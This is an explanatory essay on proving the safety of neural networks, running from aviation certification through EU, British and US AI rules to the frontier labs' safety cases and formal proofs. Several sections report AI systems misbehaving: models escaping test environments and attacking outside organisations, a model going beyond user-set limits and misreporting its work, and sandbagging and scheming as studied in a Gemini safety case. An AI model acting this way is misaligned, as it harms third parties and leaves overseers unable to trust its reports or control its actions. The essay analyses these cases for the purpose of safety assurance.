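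Engineers can instead describe the operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position, the visibility and the angle of the sun. EASA wants evidence that the data and tests cover these conditions without dangerous gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the conditions into small blocks and checking each one. If engineers divide each condition into ten ranges, three conditions give 1,000 blocks, but ten conditions give 10 billion. Even a test in every block would not prove anything about the untested inputs.

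Cofer therefore proposed two starting points. Developers could use networks of any size for functions that can do little harm, relying mainly on tests. They could also use simple networks for more critical functions, even at Level A, if the inputs were a few sensor readings with known limits and the developers could justify, for example by proof, that the network had no unintended behaviour. He thought complex networks could not yet meet the conditions for these more critical functions.

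A developer can also avoid proving much about the network by having a separate program check its output. In a demonstration Cofer describes, the program checked the network's plan for avoiding another aircraft and switched to a backup planner if the plan looked unsafe. Engineers tried it with a deliberately defective network. The checking program can be ordinary software, so developers can apply DO-178C to it and use proofs under DO-333. This approach works well if unsafe plans are easy to recognise. It is harder to use with a network that finds the runway from camera images, because checking the network's answer may require another way of finding the runway.

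### ForMuLA, MLEAP and an international standard

EASA and Collins studied proof together in the ForMuLA project and published their report in April 2023. They chose a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not immediately endanger a flight.

The team checked whether small changes in the inputs could cause large changes in the estimate, and whether the estimate moved in the right direction. For example, one requirement might be that the predicted life never increases when the measured damage increases and everything else stays the same. Engineers can state this precisely without knowing the correct answer for any particular bearing, which makes it a good candidate for proof. The team used statistical methods to help assess the quality of the data.

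EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods could supply evidence for some of the agency's main learning-assurance objectives, but that the tools would have to handle larger networks. This is encouraging for the use of proof, although both partners, EASA and Collins, had reasons to want a positive result. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals.

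ForMuLA also complicates explanations based on nationality. Collins is an American company that had mostly used formal tools to find design errors and generate tests. It proposed proof to a European regulator that was writing general objectives, but in America it used test results to get a simple product function accepted. The regulators' approaches and the purpose of each project explain this contrast better than the company's national culture does, although the comparison is limited because the two functions were different.

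The results fed into Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a larger research project that EASA launched in May 2022. Its partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a small company in Montpellier that sells formal analysis of AI systems. EASA (2026) lists the project's three topics as how well models handle new data, whether datasets are complete and representative, and whether models resist disturbances. Proof is most directly useful for the third topic. The first two depend mainly on statistics and knowledge of the conditions in which aircraft fly.

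Numalis also links this work to ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 international standard that advises organisations on how to choose and use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, with members from many countries, produced the standard. In project slides on EASA's website, Numalis describes itself as an ISO/IEC standard editor on AI robustness. The company had a commercial interest in the method, but few others would have had the knowledge to describe it. The standard gives engineers and assessors a shared vocabulary but does not require anyone in aviation to prove anything.

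### The European proposal and the joint standard

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to implement the European Union's AI Act in aviation. The proposal is general and does not yet set out how the specifications will fit into the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

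EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system could be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers could still retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a controlled process. Keeping the network fixed in service makes proof more useful, because a result about a network that changes on every flight could soon be out of date.

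Critics find the proposal either too permissive or too strict. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for aircraft if nobody can follow their inputs, processing and decisions. The American trade body AIA argues that AI should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems that carry the same risk. The AIA's principle is reasonable, but the same safety requirement may call for different evidence for a neural network, because a reviewer cannot read its weights the way they can read a conventional program line by line.

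In a draft open for comment until 12 August, EASA (2026) extended its guidance to more automated systems, including some that operate with no person present, and to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Formal methods remain one possible way to meet the draft's objectives. EASA's September summary for Asian and Pacific authorities mentions verification, robustness testing and monitoring, but not proof.

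The industry's own standard is running late. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International have worked on it together since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The two bodies hope that both regulators will accept it as they accepted DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments and that the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and with supporting reports expected in mid-2027.

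The first version covers only networks trained on examples with known answers and fixed before use, and only up to Level C. Developers may not use it for Levels A and B, because the committee could not agree on guidance for them. Like EASA's guidance, it sets objectives and allows proof but does not require it. The limit on criticality excludes the systems for which proof would be most valuable. Airbus saved money because its proofs replaced expensive tests, and developers of less critical networks have fewer tests to replace.

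EASA's main concern is the timetable, since it wants to use the standard in its new rules. If the standard is late, EASA may have to rely more on its own text, and the two regulators' approaches could diverge further.

### A runway system at Level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the FAA, examines DAL A, the assurance level that the joint standard leaves out. The team devised a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after landing, and assumed that its failure would be catastrophic. Most of the team worked for General Electric's aerospace businesses, and the study is not FAA policy.

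The system has three cameras, each with its own network. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing, and a flight computer uses the three sets of estimates to steer. The team based its study on the small runway network described above, which its creators had trained on 179,327 flight simulator images.

The team did not use DO-178C for the network. It argued for the network's safety by means of three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to approve unusual software:

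- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in the conditions it can be expected to encounter.
- **Innocuity:** any part that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

This is a goal-based approach, similar to a safety case. Each argument rests on premises that need evidence, but the study does not prescribe how to obtain it. A proof that small disturbances cannot change an estimate much could support Correctness, and so could suitable tests. Proof is therefore optional even at Level A, and the study reports no proofs about the network.

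Innocuity is the hardest property to show because nobody can identify the part of a network that serves no requirement, whereas a reviewer can look for unnecessary code in an ordinary program. The team instead tried to identify every way the network could contribute to an accident and to deal with each one, either in the network's software or elsewhere in the aircraft. It admits that proving such a list complete is hard.

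One danger is that a network may be wrong about an image that looks normal. The network cannot detect this error itself, so the team relied on three networks. The flight computer must report a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

Suppose a network made no serious error on any of the 26,396 test images. If those images were a fair random sample, engineers could be 95% confident that it makes a serious error on fewer than about one image in 8,800. An error rate of one in 8,800 would be far too high for a Level A system. But if the three networks failed independently at that rate, all three would fail on the same image only about once in 680 billion images.

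The weak point is the assumption that the three networks fail independently. The network's average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. If the three networks learned from the same images, they could also produce the same wrong output, and the flight computer would give no warning because the outputs matched. Ariane 5's main and backup units failed together for a similar reason. Paul and colleagues present the three networks only as a simple illustration, and they list how to measure a network's failure rate as an open question.

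## What the EU, Britain and the United States ask AI developers to show

Aviation authorities must approve a neural network before an airliner can rely on it, but most other AI systems reach users without any authority's approval. In their general rules and guidance on AI, the European Union, Britain and the United States mostly ask developers for tests, risk assessments and documents. They neither require nor forbid formal proof.

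| Where | Main evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Risk management, tests and technical documents | Usually the provider; an outside body for some products and biometric systems |
| EU, most advanced general-purpose models | Model evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports | The provider, outside evaluators and the European Commission |
| Britain | Tests by a government institute | The institute, which cannot block a release |
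| US federal guidance | Voluntary risk management and tests | The developer, or a government centre by agreement |
| California | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports | The public and state officials |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It classes some systems as high-risk, either because they help keep a product such as a lift or a medical device safe, or because they are used in areas such as recruitment or policing. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

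Article 9 sets no numbers. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and decides that the software should reject fewer than 2% of qualified applicants. It tests the software on 1,000 qualified applicants chosen at random. The company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2% if the software rejects 12 or fewer of them, but not if it rejects more. This result applies only to applicants like those in the sample, so the company would learn little about applicants from a profession that the sample left out.

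The company could prove some narrower properties. For example, an analysis of how data flows through the program might show that an applicant's score never depends on the date-of-birth field. Article 9 allows such evidence but gives no extra credit for it. It also gives providers no guidance comparable to DO-333, which sets out when a proof may replace a test in avionics.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and requires providers to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

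Under *Article 43*, the recruitment company checks its own compliance, as do providers of systems for most other listed uses. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an assessment by an outside "notified body" unless the provider has fully applied official standards. Products such as medical devices go through their existing approval procedures. Providers that assess themselves have little reason to pay for a proof, because no outsider will read it.

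A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. This could make automatic proofs more attractive, because Dassault's proofs began to save money only when engineers reran them on later releases. But if a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. It also states that a system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without new certification until its design changes significantly. A company that launched its recruitment software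 in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version without the new evidence.

### The late European standards

The Act states its requirements broadly and relies on standards for the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

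Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. A Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists 18 published documents and 35 in development as of July 2026. The published ones include EN 18286, on quality management, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force since 14 October. Quality management concerns how a company organises and records its work, so complying with EN 18286 shows little about how a particular model behaves. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were still drafts.

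To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let a draft skip its final vote if national members supported it at the earlier "Enquiry" stage. The committee would address any comments from that stage in the next version. The draft of *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster process, which also uses a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts.

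The hurry probably makes these standards less likely to give credit for proof. The committee that produced DO-333 worked for more than six years and had members who had already used proof on aircraft. JTC 21 must cover a much wider range of systems, by a deadline that the EU has already had to move.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 53, their providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report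 serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

Providers can show compliance through a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, until a harmonised standard exists. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

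According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator or they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which are a weak basis for an exemption because two models with the same scores may behave differently on inputs that the benchmarks leave out.

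The code does allow for something like proof, since its examples of safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. A provider that does not follow the code can offer "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, which could include a proof. The provider would still need a property precise enough to prove, and neither Article 55 nor the code contains one.

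According to the Omnibus's preamble, the code, unlike a harmonised standard, creates no presumption of conformity. A developer that signs it and wants legal certainty must therefore still persuade the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, that it has complied.

### The Commission's powers and the 2026 incidents

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says its first choice is technical discussions with providers. If these are not enough, it can demand information, require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, more than the Pentium bug cost Intel.

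Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents. If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

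The first test of these powers came from incidents during the developers' own trials. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

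*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, a company does not have to give the Commission evidence about a model it is still testing privately. But Article 55 also tells providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to do so.

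Both readings have some support in the text. The exemption seems less likely to apply if the model was already on sale when the company tested it. If it applies, the Act has a serious gap, because these models harmed outsiders before the duty to produce evidence about the models began. Aviation authorities, by comparison, control test flights of aircraft they have not yet certified.

The Commission has responded by asking about security and monitoring. As after the 737 MAX crashes, the authorities have not so far demanded proof.

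### British safety cases without a legal duty

Britain has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models that developers agree to share. It can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

The institute has also studied how a developer could turn test results into a safety case. Its researchers helped to write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out how to argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The argument has four steps:

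1. List the ways in which the model could cause harm, such as helping a beginner break into a company's network.
2. For each one, choose test tasks that the model would have to manage before it could cause that harm.
3. Test the model on these tasks, giving it suitable tools and instructions.
4. If it fails, argue that it could not do the real thing either.

The fourth step is the weakest, since a model may fail a test only because the testers used it badly. The argument also stops working once models can pass the tests. A developer whose model has broken into outside organisations can hardly claim that the model is unable to do so, and would have to argue instead that its safeguards are adequate.

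Another paper by institute researchers, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), gives mathematics a larger role. It considers a model trained by having AI systems argue against each other. The safety case needs four claims: that the model has become good at debating, that this makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest while in use, and that its users can tolerate occasional errors. Theorems about the rules of the debate could support the second claim. The others depend on experiments, monitoring and knowledge of where people will use the model.

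In November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks could range from reading a company's documents to testing its models directly, so their value will depend on how much access the checkers get and what they can do if a company fails a check.

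### American guidance, state laws and a proposed federal duty

The main US federal guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organisations to identify, measure and manage the risks of an AI system. The framework is voluntary and lets organisations choose their methods. A NIST centre, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, also tests advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the centre access to their models before and after release.

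States have gone further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar.

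California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The law gives Californians more information about developers' safety work, but it does not require a state official to judge whether that work is good enough.

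Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger federal system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The system would require risk assessments and outside testing for the leading developers and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

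A mandatory assessment could protect large companies from competition. If one cost $10 million, it would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a company earning $20 billion a year, but 20% from one earning $50 million. European procurement law stopped RATP from naming the B method because of a similar concern about competition.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms, as California does for its strictest duties, and by requiring particular results rather than particular methods. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details of Amodei's plan, but outside testing could still be useful, and the incidents of 2026 give outsiders some reason to want it.

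### Older practices and simpler causes

The link to older practice is clearest in Britain. The Ministry of Defence adopted safety cases for software in 2004, and the template for cyberattacks uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a notation developed by the London safety consultancy Adelard. But the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from AI research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the idea did not simply pass down through British safety engineers.

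For AI, the EU has also reused a system it has applied to many products since the 1980s, in which the law sets broad requirements, standards bodies work out the details and notified bodies carry out some assessments. Safety engineers have some influence on the international standards that European committees can adopt. Portail Qualité lists a series of standards in development on AI and functional safety, the field of IEC 61508.

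None of the three chairs of the working groups behind the code of practice's safety chapter came from safety engineering. Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio are AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. One of the vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had earlier helped set up Britain's institute, so ideas about AI evidence moved between countries much as formal methods had.

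American practice has changed the most. In 1985 the Department of Defense required formal verification for its highest security rating, but today's federal guidance on AI is voluntary. NIST is linked to that earlier period as the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, which was Stephen Walker's first choice to evaluate secure computers.

Where developers are based explains much of the remaining difference. Most of the leading Western developers are American, and several are based in California, which can therefore regulate them directly. The EU can control access to a large market, so rules about products on sale suit it. Britain has a smaller market and needs these companies' cooperation to test their models early, which may explain why its institute has relied on agreements.

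Nobody has written a specification that covers everything a general-purpose model should and should not do, so there is no complete set of requirements to prove a model against. This is enough to explain why the EU, Britain and the United States all rely on tests, without appealing to geography or tradition. Even in France, where RATP had required proof of its trains' software, the AI Act leaves proof optional.

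RATP could both reject a product and judge the evidence for it. The British institute has technical staff but cannot reject a model. The AI Office is closer to RATP's position because it can restrict a model and hire experts to examine it. The Omnibus's preamble also says the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. If the office asks for a proof, it would do better to start with the software that confines a model during testing than with the model itself, because engineers can list exactly which outside computers a test environment may contact and have proved similar properties of small operating-system kernels.

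## Tests, safety cases and proofs at the leading AI developers

The AI Office can restrict a model, but the company that built it decides whether to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base that decision mainly on tests, and they have also begun to write structured arguments about risk. AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce, though so far for mathematics and ordinary software rather than for the models themselves.

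### Thresholds, risk reports and who decides

All three companies have policies on severe risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, the earliest from September 2023. These policies typically set capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might become able to do. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

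OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An aircraft maker cannot do this, because a competitor's weaker safeguards do not change what the aviation authority requires for certification.

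Anthropic's first policy went further by committing the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping some requirements and relying more on risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers how to choose outside reviewers of these reports and what access to give them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, can ask for a review and can approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes.

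Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from dangerous capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before the company releases a model broadly. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

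The same criticism applies to the other two companies, although Anthropic has partly addressed it. RATP's engineers worked for the customer, whereas the people who make the final decision about an AI model work for its developer.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was less lazy than before but fell short on staying within the limits users had set and on telling them accurately what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both.

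In an invented example of such a comparison, testers give an old and a new model 1,000 tasks each, with permission to change files in one folder only. The old model changes something outside the folder in 10 tasks, and the new one does so in 25. The difference of 15 is about two and a half times the typical variation from chance, so the new model is probably worse. If users gave the new model a million similar tasks a day, it would make changes outside the folder in about 25,000 of them, compared with about 10,000 for the old model.

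OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds would not necessarily catch a model that misreports its work, because they concern what a model is able to do, and even a fairly weak model can misreport. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes a model that was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

Proof could help with one of Astra's two failures. Ordinary software can block any change to a file outside the permitted folder, and engineers could prove that it does so whatever the model outputs. Honest reporting is much harder to specify. A program can check the claim "I ran the tests" against a log, but checking "I fixed the problem" may take a person who understands the problem.

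OpenAI gave up a planned product because of these tests, so they have some influence on the company's decisions. However, OpenAI chose the tests and set the pass mark. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

### Benchmarks and tiger teams

AI developers relied on test scores before any rule required them. David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) describes how DARPA organised research on speech and language from the 1980s. Competing teams received the same training data, and a referee scored their programs on data the teams had not seen. Funders could then see which teams were making progress without having to judge their theories.

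Image recognition worked in a similar way. In a 2012 competition, programs had five guesses at the right label for each photograph. A neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed it for about 15% of photographs, while the runner-up missed it for 26%. Much of the field adopted neural networks because of this result. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

Researchers accepted benchmark scores from one another long before any regulator was involved, which is better evidence of a professional culture than most of the earlier cases offer. But they also had a practical reason to use benchmarks. Nobody can precisely define what a cat looks like in a photograph, but photographs of cats are easy to collect, so labelled examples took the place of a specification. This makes it hard to tell how much of the practice came from culture and how much from necessity.

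Developers also pay people to try to make a model misbehave, a practice borrowed from computer security. The US Air Force's "tiger teams" did much the same to computers in the early 1970s, and Roger Schell's objection that the attackers may have missed a way in still applies. A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging, whereas the faulty Pentium's errors did not depend on whether anyone was testing it.

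### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Robin Bloomfield was a founder of Adelard, the consultancy that developed the notation used in Britain's safety case template for cyberattacks, so the review brought experience from older safety-critical industries to AI.

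The safety case claims that the model, when used inside the company, cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This avoids having to show that the model's aims are good. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people.
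2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the claim follows. Phuong and colleagues supported the first premise by citing other researchers and comparing the model with human employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same level of skill to do the same. For the second premise, they relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

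This comparison is the weakest step. Barrett and colleagues point out that people under ordinary oversight have caused severe harm without stealth. Their two examples are CrowdStrike's faulty update and a 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. Knight released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital is a poor example by the reviewers' own standard, because its losses were below their $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, while scheming is deliberate. But CrowdStrike's losses did pass the threshold, and a scheming model could cause harm in the same way as an honest mistake. The reviewers were therefore right that the first premise needs much better evidence.

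They also judged how strongly the test results supported two claims, by asking how much more likely the results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. The results gave moderate support to the claim that the model was bad at these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks the dangerous kind of stealth, and that a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the reader's confidence that the model lacks this ability to 95%. But if a stealthy model would fail half the time, because the testers used it badly or because it was sandbagging, confidence rises only to about 66%. Barrett and colleagues did not put numbers on their own judgement because any estimate would be highly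 subjective.

The safety case also does not specify when it would stop being valid, or whether "internal" use includes all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The model is supposed to be safe because it lacks certain abilities, but Google has commercial reasons to improve some of them.

The review may be harsher than the safety case deserved. Barrett and colleagues judged the case as support for a release decision, but they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or had meant it only as research. They also accept that the gaps in the case reflect the state of the whole field. Their review took about four person-months, which is little for such a large-scale product, and was possible only because the company had published its argument.

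OpenAI now wants developers to produce this kind of document earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it had shelved Astra, argues that developers should not continue any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

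### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want stronger evidence than a safety case built on tests. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed combining three things:

- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier:** a program that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

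For example, an AI might control the pump that fills a tank that can hold 100 units of water. Each minute, it chooses to add u units, where u is between 0 and 5. In the world model, the gauge is never wrong by more than 2 units, and only the pump adds water. The specification is that the tank must never overflow.

If the gauge reads g, the true level is at most g + 2. A small program can therefore accept the AI's choice only when

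g + 2 + u ≤ 100

and otherwise add nothing. If the tank is not overflowing at the start, it never will. Either the inequality keeps the level at or below 100, or the pump adds nothing and the level cannot rise. The AI can be a neural network of any size, because the proof does not depend on how it chooses u. David Cofer's demonstration for aircraft, in which a separate program checked a network's plans, used the same idea.

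Suppose the gauge sticks at 50. The program will let the AI add 5 units every minute until the tank overflows, much as the 737 MAX's flight-control software acted on a false sensor reading. The world model could allow for a stuck gauge, but then the program could never prove that adding water was safe. The engineers would at least learn from the failed proof that they needed a second gauge.

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue this approach, directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, develop AI systems that could use the tools, and try the results in areas such as energy networks. RATP also paid for its own proof tools, but it was the customer for the software developed with them. ARIA does not buy systems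 such as power stations, so other organisations will have to ask for the proofs, even if the tools are excellent.

### Can anyone write the specification?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can describe the world or define safety well enough. This objection is convincing for a general-purpose assistant. Advice about a medicine might help most people but endanger someone who forgot to mention an allergy. A specification would have to cover every such answer, and a world model would have to predict how each reader would act on it.

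Supporters can reply that engineers do not need to model everything to put limits on a narrower system. The tank example shows how this can work, and the proofs about line 14 and seL4 show that it can work in real software. But limiting the claim to narrower systems leaves out the general-purpose models from which developers earn much of their money. The argument is stronger for the systems around such a model, because engineers can list which files it may change or which payments it may approve, even if they cannot define a good answer.

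Another approach would be to work out how a model produces its answers and then look for dangerous mechanisms. A complete account might give engineers something definite to check, as a circuit diagram does for a chip. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult. In December, Anthropic's interpretability team therefore moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully, towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

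The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They provide useful evidence of what a model is doing on the occasions someone checks, but a proof would have to cover every occasion.

### What AI does to the cost of proof

AI can now write proofs that would once have taken specialists years. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents had formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents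 also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The proof of seL4, by comparison, took about 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because both mathematical projects started from proofs that people had already worked out. But most proof obligations for software are long and tedious rather than deep, which should suit AI well.

Making proofs easier to produce does not reduce the rest of the work. In Mentré's figures for a New York metro line, interactive proof made up only about 16% of the work listed. The largest task was writing down precisely what the software should do. If AI had done that too, someone who understood trains would still have had to check the result.

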